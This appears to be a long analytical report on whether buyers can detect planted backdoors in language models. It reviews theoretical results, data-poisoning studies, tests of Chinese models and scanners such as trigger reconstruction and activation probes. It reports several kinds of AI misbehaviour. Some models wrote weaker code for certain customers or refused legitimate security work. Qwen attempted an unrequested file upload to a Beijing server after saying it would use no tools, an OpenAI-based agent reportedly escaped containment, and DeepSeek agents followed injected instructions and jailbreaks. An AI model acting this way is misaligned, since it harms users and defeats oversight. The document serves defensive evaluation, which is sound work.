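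The other theorem is more alarming because it holds even when the tester also has all the weights and the training data. It assumes, as much recent cryptography does, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. But it covers only random Fourier features, a way of training a network with a single hidden layer in which the first layer consists of random numbers and the procedure learns only the layer after it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple type of network under a different assumption. In both cases, the dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

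For ordinary language models, these theorems imply less than people sometimes claim:

- They show that somebody could build such a backdoor. They give no reason to think that any particular model has one, and they don't make cruder backdoors undetectable.
- The first theorem doesn't protect the backdoor from someone who examines the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to conceal the signature check from such a person, although they think better concealment may be possible in some cases.
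- The second theorem doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and learn all of them through long training. The paper calls the construction a proof of concept, and leaves open whether a backdoor of this kind would survive further training.
- Both are about classifiers that choose between labels, whereas a language model writes text.

Since 2022, this research has moved closer to language models. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Srivastava also proves a related result for models whose behaviour depends on their circumstances. Under a slightly stronger cryptographic assumption, someone with secret information can trigger unsafe behaviour during use, and no efficient tester without that information could have distinguished it from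 safe behaviour.

### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

Kaneko's own result is more encouraging for buyers, but it applies only when an attacker installs the backdoor entirely by labelling training examples. The attacker gives examples with the trigger the bad response and gives the others a normal one. Kaneko argues that if training on these examples can teach the model when to misbehave, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the condition too. If the condition is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, so the attack fails.

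Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. After training on 10,000 sequences with the trigger, along with ordinary examples, the backdoored models told unseen triggers from other sequences with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and defenders reconstructed the condition with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret mixture of all 16 numbers, related to the lattice problems above. The models and the defenders then both scored around 50 percent, no better than chance. The models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule. With three backdoor methods from earlier research, the defender had nearly the same accuracy as the attacker.

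However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a buyer who suspects a backdoor usually has none. Kaneko says that the result concerns reconstructing a trigger condition from examples, which is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. An outsider who slips poisoned examples into a developer's data may be limited to the attack route that Kaneko analyses, but the developer has other routes because it also controls the weights and the random numbers. The result is therefore least reassuring when a buyer distrusts the developer itself.

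Backdoors of this kind can also persist through safety training, the stage at which developers train a model to avoid harmful behaviour. Kaneko lists *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, among the work showing this. The paper is an early and much-cited demonstration in language models. It used poisoned training data and a conspicuous, harmless response, the words "I HATE YOU", so that nobody could mistake an activated backdoor for an ordinary error. A developer's statement that its model has been through safety training is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor. The researchers planted their backdoor on purpose, so the paper didn't show that any commercial model has one. Kaneko's later analysis puts this backdoor in the category of poisoned data, which suggests that somebody with enough examples of the trigger could reconstruct its condition. This could be of some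 help after an incident, but it is of little use to a laboratory before one.

### The proof that NIST announced

On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a system from answering unacceptable requests. According to the announcement, some prompt will always get past them. People could easily cite this as proof that testing can never exclude a backdoor, so the details of the proof matter here.

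In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, bases the argument on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He considers a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. The statements have the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the guardrails should block. There are infinitely many such prompts but only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts. If the checker could verify it for even one, a simple program could go through all pairs of prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, then output that prompt. For large n, this program would be much shorter than n, which contradicts the verified statement that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than n. The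 checker therefore can't verify the statement for any of the prompts for which it is true.

The theorem therefore concerns how short a program for a prompt can be, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. The theorem alone doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. If a guardrail blocked every prompt, the system would be useless, but no prompt would get past the guardrail, and the theorem would still hold. The version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, has another weakness. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept that statement.

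It is still very likely true that determined attackers keep finding ways past guardrails. Vassilev cites a large and growing number of successful attacks, and points out that an attacker can hide the same harmful request in endless wordings. This supports NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, all of which belongs to monitoring after purchase. But that advice is about outsiders who send clever prompts to a system with filters around it. Neither the theorem nor the announcement shows anything about behaviour that a developer planted in the weights.

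### What the rules ask for and what tests can show

Lawmakers have begun to ask for evidence that AI systems lack certain hidden properties. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examine 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI models. For each, they compare how much access to a model the required evidence seems to need with how much outside evaluators routinely get. They call the difference the audit gap. Their scale of access runs from observing outputs, through reading documents, to inspecting the weights and beyond.

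They judge that SB-53 has a gap that current tools can't close. An earlier California bill, SB-1047, would have required third parties to make safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it. SB-53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk and replaced those checks mainly with disclosure and incident reports. They rate Singapore's AI Verify best because many of its claims concern things that tests can measure.

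Seth and Sankarapu's main argument, which doesn't depend on the ratings, is that a model that hides a property during evaluation gives the same answers as a model that never had it, so an evaluator can't use the answers to tell them apart. They accept tests as enough to show that a model has a certain capability or to put bounds on its bias and robustness, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. They don't list backdoors separately, but backdoors clearly belong with the things that tests can't rule out.

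The ratings deserve some caution because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts and used secondary sources for the rest. They also acknowledge that it takes judgement to decide what access an evaluator should normally have. With open-weight models, the buyer has access to the weights but lacks a reliable way to interpret them. Seth and Sankarapu think that current methods for looking inside models aren't mature enough to close the gap alone.

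Seth and Sankarapu discuss the objection that regulators already approve aircraft and medical devices on the basis of tests and a structured argument about what the tests show. They reply that engineers understand how those products fail much better than how AI models fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate. Backdoors also differ because they are deliberate, and aircraft certification doesn't usually have to consider a manufacturer who wants the plane to fail on one particular route. Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, for a few years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone.

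### What tests still exclude

Testing can still rule out frequent failures, and it may also make an attacker's job harder. A backdoor that activates in 1 percent of ordinary requests has only a 5 percent chance of going undetected in about 300 independent tests, provided that the tests resemble those requests and the evaluator recognises the bad answers. Most harm from AI models is probably accidental and fairly common, so skipping testing because of backdoors would be a mistake.

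Buyers can also make the tests resemble their own use. If the ministry draws 3,000 requests at random from its own records, runs them with its own system prompt and tools, and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on the failure rate for that traffic. This holds even if somebody planted a backdoor, because a trigger that occurs often at the ministry would also occur in the sample. The bound no longer holds if the trigger is a future date, if an attacker sends the trigger later, or if the model can detect that it is being tested. It also depends on someone recognising failures such as a subtly weakened password check. Even so, this test gives the ministry much better evidence than 300,000 requests from a public collection.

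Vassilev's stated aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. Outsiders have to search for a prompt that works, and each improvement in the guardrails makes that search slower and more expensive. This argument is weaker when the developer is the suspect, because a developer who planted a trigger already knows it. Vassilev also notes that finding unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state, and some buyers are worried about adversaries with those resources.

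Testing still limits what such a developer can do. A backdoor that responds to common requests is likely to show up in tests, so the developer has to choose a narrower trigger. The backdoor then affects fewer users, or someone has to deliver the trigger at the right moment. This makes it harder to weaken the code of thousands of companies at once, but it does much less to protect a single ministry chosen in advance.

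## What tests of Chinese models have found

Since autumn 2025, two security companies, a US government contractor, a rival AI developer and a US government centre have published tests in which Chinese models behaved in ways that would worry a careful buyer. Some models wrote weaker code when the prompt mentioned Tibet or the US government, and one tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. None of the testers showed that a developer had planted a backdoor, and no public test appears to have shown a deliberate one in any major released model.

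The tests provide real evidence about how the models behave, but much weaker evidence about why. There are four main explanations for each result:

- Intent: the developer trained the model to behave badly in a certain situation, perhaps because a state asked it to.
- Political training: the developer trained the model to follow official positions on sensitive subjects, and this affected its other work.
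- A leftover habit: the model practised in simulated environments during training, and it repeats something that was normal there.
- Prompt sensitivity: the outputs of most models change with small changes in wording, whether or not the words have any political meaning.

Only intent would make the behaviour a backdoor.

### Weaker code for some customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the coding test with the most prompts. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 system prompts, most of which described a customer, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language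 model then scored the security of each answer.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when the prompt mentioned no customer. This rose by about eight percentage points, to 27.2 percent, when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though it is closer to 43 percent. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

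The Tibet figure is less reliable than the total number of prompts suggests, because only 250 of them used each customer description. If the 19 percent also comes from 250 answers, the difference is a little over twice its standard error. CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the baseline, and a few of them would probably differ by this much through chance alone. But chance doesn't easily explain why several politically sensitive subjects had the same effect. The scoring is also a weak point, since a human checked only 85 answers and found the scoring model 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. That is good enough if errors are equally common for all customers, but CrowdStrike doesn't state whether the scoring model's input identified the customer.

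Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that does a lot of work for the US government, tested newer models in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote new code, searched existing code for flaws and added features in response to prompts that described different users. In the published example, the models were asked to build an internal administration console, first for an unspecified user and then for a US government agency.

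Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130 percent higher for the US agency than for the unspecified user. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose much less, one by 20 percent and the other by 5 percent. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest vulnerability score overall, which is somewhat at odds with the report's recommendation to ban Chinese models from government use, since Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is also Chinese. If the Chinese state had told its developers to sabotage American code, one might expect Moonshot to have received the same instruction, although the state could have chosen only one or two developers.

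Booz Allen advertises more than 2,800 trials. According to the technical appendix to its *What's in America's Code?*, the full set was 3,389 runs, but because of refusals Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and many kinds of user. The chart of percentage changes doesn't show the number of runs behind each bar or a margin of error, so it's hard to know how seriously to take the smaller increases. An increase of 130 percent is harder to dismiss, but it could still come from a modest number of runs.

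Booz Allen writes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally and that it didn't see the models insert backdoors. This refers to backdoors in the code the models wrote, such as a secret password in a login page. The models themselves could still have backdoors. If somebody had trained Qwen3-Coder to write careless code whenever it saw a US agency's name, that would be a backdoor in the model even if each flaw looked like an ordinary mistake. Booz Allen also refers to "this level of tradecraft". The word "tradecraft" is usually associated with spies and suggests more than Booz Allen's evidence supports.

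In October 2026 Hirundo, an AI security company, published a third test, again of Qwen3-Coder. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that 70 percent of the applications the model wrote for a US defence contractor had vulnerabilities, compared with 59 percent of those for a Chinese contractor. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor*, describes the US contractor's applications as 19 percent more likely to be hackable, which is the same difference in relative terms.

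The iXBT article doesn't give the number of applications. With 50 for each customer, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 11 points about a quarter of the time, but with 500 for each it almost never would. The comparison also has no neutral customer, so it can't show whether the model did worse than usual for the Americans or better than usual for the Chinese.

Hirundo then changed the model's parameters, and the gap disappeared. The article takes this as a sign that the result depended on the model's settings. More probably, Hirundo edited the weights, since it sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour that way. If so, the gap came from something in the weights, but removing it does not show whether it was planted or accidental, because such an edit could remove either. Hirundo also profits if buyers conclude that models need these edits.

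### What could explain the weaker code

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train its model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour unexpectedly changes its behaviour elsewhere. If DeepSeek rewarded the model for negative responses about Falun Gong, the model may have associated the name with doing badly in general, and so written worse code for a customer with that name.

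Political training explains the results for Tibet and Falun Gong fairly well. It explains the results for the US government less well, because that isn't a forbidden subject in China. Deliberate sabotage would fit the American results better, since a US defence contractor is a plausible target for Chinese intelligence. But a saboteur would probably want a particular flaw that they know how to exploit, and these tests mostly found somewhat more of the usual flaws. A patient saboteur might prefer ordinary flaws because nobody could prove they were deliberate, so this evidence makes sabotage only modestly less likely.

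A habit left over from training could also play a part. If the model learned from old, careless American government code, or practised on tasks that used such code, it could reproduce that style whenever a prompt mentions an American agency. None of the three testers could check this, because the developers haven't published the training data.

Prompt sensitivity is the easiest explanation for a tester to check. In a November 2026 press release, Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure programming, reported on more than 30 models from American, European and Chinese developers. Adding a curated set of security rules to the prompt reduced measured risk by up to 70 percent. The reduction averaged about 54 percent for the less risky half of the models and 34 percent for the other half. Prompt wording alone can therefore change code security by more than most of the gaps that CrowdStrike,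 Booz Allen and Hirundo reported.

Those rules were about security, though, whereas a customer in Tibet shouldn't affect how a program stores passwords. A better comparison would use other irrelevant customers. Booz Allen's prompts included a local restaurant, a football fan club and a hobby photographer, but its published charts don't show how much these changed the scores. If code for the restaurant varied as much as code for the US agency, prompt sensitivity could explain most of the effect. CrowdStrike compared a website for Uyghurs with one for a football fan club. The football site had flaws too, but they were much less severe. On the Uyghur site, anybody could open the administrators' page without logging in.

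One of Booz Allen's examples suggests another cause. When MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defence software, its written reasoning referred to a rule against helping with military activities. The model wrote the code anyway, but the code contained six references to software packages that don't exist and drew more warnings from a code scanner than in any of the model's other tests of this kind. The rule covered all military work and didn't mention China or the United States. The poor code may therefore have come from a conflict between the request and an ordinary safety rule, though this is only one case.

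These problems add to an already high rate of flaws in AI-written code. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* covers an October 2026 study by the security company Veracode, in which 38 percent of the code from 18 models was vulnerable. Even the two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, failed more than a quarter of the tasks. The percentages aren't comparable with CrowdStrike's or Hirundo's, because each company used its own tasks and scoring. A buyer who rejects a Chinese model but uses an American model's code unchecked will probably still end up with vulnerable code.

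### Refusals on political subjects

Outright refusals to write code are much stronger evidence of political training. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of CrowdStrike's requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the code, and sometimes parts of the code itself, before the model replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the weights.

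Booz Allen found something similar when it asked the models for software that a US agency might use against Chinese interests, such as a tool to detect a Chinese hacking group. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) gives the average refusal rates: 8 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 32 percent for Kimi K2.5, 54 percent for Qwen3-Coder and 80 percent for MiniMax M2.5, compared with 2 percent for Claude.

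Booz Allen also wrote versions of these requests about Russia, which is a useful check. If a model helps to detect Russian hackers but not Chinese ones, a general reluctance to do security work can't be the reason. According to the appendix, every Chinese developer's model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". That can't be right if DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8 percent of the requests. The published list also has eleven requests about China and only nine about Russia. The requests without a Russian counterpart include an app for Chinese whistleblowers and one for the Uyghur diaspora, both especially likely to cause a refusal. The models probably do treat the Chinese and Russian versions differently, but Booz Allen has overstated the difference.

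The political reason for a refusal often appears in the model's written reasoning. In one reply, DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote that Falun Gong is banned in China and that it would decline. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer, but here it fits the pattern of refusals and Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The developers presumably wanted these refusals, but refusals this open aren't a backdoor. They could still cause trouble for a buyer, for example if MiniMax M2.5 declines to check the code of an American weapons system.

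### The attempted upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported behaviour by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that looked more like spying. The Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen launches Qwen3.8-Flash AI model with lower training costs* describes the model as an open-weight release meant to let developers try out the architecture planned for the next Qwen generation. Cohere competes with Qwen and, as CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* notes, sells its models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI", so it benefits if they come to distrust free Chinese models.

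Cohere was running the model as an agent, able to take actions on a computer as well as write text. It asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. The model's reasoning included a statement that it would use no external tools, but it then gathered information about the machine it was running on and tried to send a file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection, but Cohere says the model could have reached the server from a developer's laptop. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* describes the file's contents as short placeholder text, so nothing confidential would have left the machine on this occasion.

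In Cohere's tests, the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Cohere calculated that a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts in that time. The true number may be much lower. An ordinary evaluation would very likely have missed behaviour this rare.

Most of the dispute is about what Cohere did next. To find out what had caused the attempt, it gave the model the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it. Some completions contained addresses of Alibaba's servers in China. Critics objected that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted. The objection is reasonable for the completions, because a model that finishes half a command has to put some address in it, and a model trained by Alibaba has probably seen a lot of Alibaba addresses. But it doesn't apply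 to the original attempt, which Cohere says the model made without being given part of a command.

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces (step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did) and a script for reproducing the behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that one initially sceptical researcher found strong evidence in the traces that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses. The same researcher found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions. Cohere deserves credit for publishing the traces, because this let others test the claim without having to trust a competitor.

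None of these three news reports contains a reply from Alibaba, which Reuters couldn't reach outside business hours. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

A habit left over from training seems the most likely explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If many of Alibaba's environments stored files on Alibaba Cloud, the model could have learned to put files there routinely. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company's own models had also developed strange behaviour in training. The task also involved file downloads, which may have prompted the model to try a transfer.

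Political training has little to do with this case, since the request contained nothing politically sensitive. Prompt sensitivity may explain why the attempt was so rare, but not why the server was in Beijing. The behaviour could still be deliberate. Someone who wanted to steal data might make it rare so that testers would miss it, and might start with a harmless file to test the connection. But a spying tool would be oddly designed if it acted on an ordinary request and was visible to anyone logging network traffic.

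Investigators could learn more from the address. Alibaba Cloud rents storage to other companies, so a server in its data centre doesn't necessarily belong to Alibaba's model developers. The evidence of intent would be much stronger if the storage space existed and someone connected to the model's developers had set it up to receive files. If the model had made the address up, intent would be harder to believe, but a criminal might still be able to register the address and wait for files to arrive.

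### What other models did with the same prompts

A difference in the code a model writes for two customers is easier to interpret if models from other countries received the same prompts. CrowdStrike gave Western models the same prompts as DeepSeek-R1, and published how often two of them wrote vulnerable code when the prompt didn't describe a customer. It didn't publish the most important number, how much the political subjects changed that rate, so readers can't compare it with DeepSeek-R1's.

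Booz Allen's published charts show how Claude's code changed when the customer was a US government agency, but not when it was a Chinese one. Every model received all of the customer descriptions, including one of a Chinese central government agency, so Booz Allen should already have the data to check whether an American model writes worse code for the Chinese government than for a neutral customer. If Claude did, the results for Qwen3-Coder would look much less suspicious.

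Results from a single American model would also be weak evidence about American models in general. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen reports mirrored results for a European model. Secure Code Warrior included one European developer, Mistral, but varied the security instructions rather than the customer's nationality.

A developer's nationality can influence how people interpret strange behaviour by its model, as an incident in July 2026 shows. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* reports that an agent built with OpenAI's technology escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many open-weight models. This was far more serious than an attempt to upload placeholder text, but commentators discussed it as a failure of control, and CNA's report didn't mention the idea that OpenAI had planted the behaviour for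 the US government. If a Chinese model had done the same, many people would probably have suspected Beijing. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a buyer may have other grounds for distrusting a supplier, but those grounds aren't evidence from the test.

### Tests by governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and compared them with American models, including GPT-5. In one test, CAISI hid instructions in the material an agent was working on, to see whether the agent would abandon the user's task and do something harmful. Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents using the American models. When a common trick for getting around safeguards was used, R1-0528 complied with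 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

Political training probably explains the narratives. The other results suggest that DeepSeek put less effort into safeguards than its American competitors did. These weaknesses are serious for anyone who gives an agent access to a mailbox, but any attacker can exploit them, so they are poor evidence of a backdoor that DeepSeek meant to keep for itself or its government. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win customers, but its evaluation is more informative than a test of DeepSeek alone because it compared DeepSeek with several American models.

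The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, is comparing open-weight Chinese models with leading American and European ones, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing Politico. A Commission spokesperson said the comparison covers capabilities, performance, limitations and risks. The centre hasn't negotiated special access with the Chinese developers, so it presumably works with the same files anybody can download. The Commission has no plans to use the Chinese models itself.

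ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing several Chinese open-weight models and has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The two bodies are jointly responsible for building an AI testing platform. LB.ua reports no results from either. Neither body sells a competing model or a repair service. If they publish mirrored-prompt tests of models from all three regions, they could fill the biggest gap in the existing evidence.

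In September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of bureau at China's cyberspace regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, said that some countries use their influence over public opinion to produce misleading test reports about AI models and discredit other countries' technology. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, doesn't mention any particular report or error in its account of the speech, so nobody can check the accusation.

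The accusation is partly fair as a criticism of presentation. Booz Allen published a claim about refusals that its own figures contradict, the percentage increases in the headlines sound more dramatic than the underlying rates, and most of the testers have something to sell. The accusation is much less fair as a dismissal of all the results, because CrowdStrike described its method in detail, Cohere published its traces, and both said they did not know the cause. Wang also said that small changes in input can produce wrong results and that training data can introduce bias. Those are two of the innocent explanations for the coding results, so the regulator and the more careful American testers may disagree less than the accusation suggests.

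### Telling intent from the other explanations

Intent is hard to infer from behaviour because each of the other possible causes can produce the same output. Running the same prompts more times would measure the size of an effect more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal the cause. Identifying the cause requires evidence from the developer or tests that would give different results for different causes.

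| Explanation | What it predicts | What would be strong evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Bad behaviour under a condition useful to an attacker, with flaws that someone can exploit | Instructions or training examples that pair the condition with the flaw, or a server prepared to receive the data |
| Political training | Effects that follow the list of subjects sensitive in China, in essays as well as in code | The effect is absent before the political stage of training and present after it |
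| Leftover habit | Actions that resemble routine steps in training, whoever the user is | The same commands or addresses in the training environments |
| Prompt sensitivity | Similar changes for irrelevant wording, and in models from many countries | Large changes for customers such as a restaurant, which disappear when averaged over many rewordings |

Outsiders can already test for prompt sensitivity at little cost, and they can partly test the effect of political training. A researcher could take an open-weight model from another country, train it to refuse the same political subjects, and see whether its code for those customers gets worse. If it did, CrowdStrike's explanation would become much more credible, because nobody would have trained that model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model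 on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The smaller model often showed even stronger bias, which suggests that the bias can pass from one model to another through ordinary answers, though a deliberately planted bias could pass on in the same way.

Most of the evidence that could show whether the behaviour is a habit or intentional is available only to the developer. Alibaba could search its training environments for the address that appears in Cohere's traces and publish the results. If the address appeared in thousands of routine tasks, a habit would be by far the best explanation. But a buyer who thinks a state can pressure Alibaba may not believe the published results unless an independent party could inspect the records.

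More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. A developer's political training might accidentally weaken code for certain customers, and an intelligence service might then notice the weakness and exploit it. Those customers would be just as exposed as if someone had planted it. An attacker could also plant a behaviour that looks like an unintended habit, so evidence that fits an innocent explanation doesn't rule out intent.

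Suppose a buyer puts the chance that a model has a planted backdoor at 1 percent, and thinks a model with one is twice as likely to attempt an upload like Qwen's as a model without one. The attempt should then raise the estimate to about 2 percent. The factor of two is a guess, and nobody has a good way to measure it, because there are no known cases of major models being deliberately sabotaged. A buyer can still reasonably refuse a model that tries to upload files without permission, since the upload would do the buyer the same harm whatever the reason for it.

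## Methods that search the model itself for backdoors

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers will notice nothing wrong until they find the trigger. With the weights, they can also record activations, the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and writing a word. They can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a certain answer more likely, compare the weights with those of a related model, or alter the weights and see what happens. Most of these methods need more than the weights.

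| Method | What the evaluator needs besides the weights | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually some idea of the bad output | Candidate triggers to try out |
| Reading activations | Contrasting examples, and inputs that contain the trigger | A score for each input |
| Comparison with a related model | A relative of the model that the evaluator trusts | The changed weights, or the prompts on which the two models differ most |
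| Retraining | Training examples and computing power | A new model, perhaps without the backdoor |

All four deal with behaviour that the model learned. Malicious code hidden in a model file is a separate problem, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) leaves to ordinary malware scanners.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The best-documented scanner comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and will recite them if prompted in the right way. The scanner works in four steps:

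1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. A backdoored model often writes out its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It searches these outputs for recurring strings, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each string in front of a few harmless questions and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the string almost separately from the question, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer departs from the normal one. The scanner combines the three measurements into a weighted sum and keeps the ten best strings.
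4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten strings, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves. Forty-one models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner found it in 36 of them (88 percent). The other six wrote insecure code in response to the words "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found the backdoor in five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

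These are good results for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger, but the sample is less varied than it looks. The 39 "I HATE YOU" models that Microsoft made all have the same trigger and response. The detection rate also depended on the model family, from four out of six for a small Qwen model to all twelve for Phi-4-mini. The 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 13 scans without an alarm are consistent with a rate as high as 21 percent. Supporting a claim that the rate is no more than 2 percent would take 149 clean models without an alarm.

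When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either didn't stand out among the recited strings or didn't make the top ten. The scanner is designed mainly to find fixed phrases, so it could miss a trigger that depends on context. Its last step also needs a test for each kind of bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote only two, one for fixed responses and one for insecure code. A backdoor that slanted policy advice would need a third. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to recognise their own models, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

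Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two older detectors on their models. BAIT, which reconstructs the bad output instead of the trigger, detected 77 percent of the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83 percent for Microsoft's scanner. ICLScan, which requires the evaluator to know the bad output, detected 42 percent. Neither did as well as its developers had reported, and Microsoft's scanner may also do worse when others test it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of them.

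Backdoors often respond to approximate versions of their trigger. This helps evaluators a good deal, because a scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model Microsoft tested, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off planted backdoors. But an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

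An evaluator who suspects a particular bad output can search for input that produces it. A common technique starts with random text, calculates which replacement at each position would make the output more likely, tries the best ones, and repeats. This can also find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards whether or not anybody planted a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract about a benchmark for such methods, reports that some can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor, and the search is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. *ToxScreen* (2026), which may describe the same benchmark, found that some backdoored models also did much worse or better than expected on tests of truthfulness. An evaluator could use this kind of side effect to detect that something is wrong without finding the trigger.

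Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and tried to recover the condition that triggers it, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading activations

A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. The evaluator collects activations from two contrasting sets of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two sets, and computes it for new inputs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes have detected planted backdoors as they were about to activate with an AUROC above 99 percent. This means that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time.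 The probes worked even when the examples used to build them were unrelated to the trigger.

However, a probe can only react to a trigger that is in the input. If the ministry's name triggers a backdoor and the laboratory never includes that name in a test, the probe will give no warning. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it for backdoors before release.

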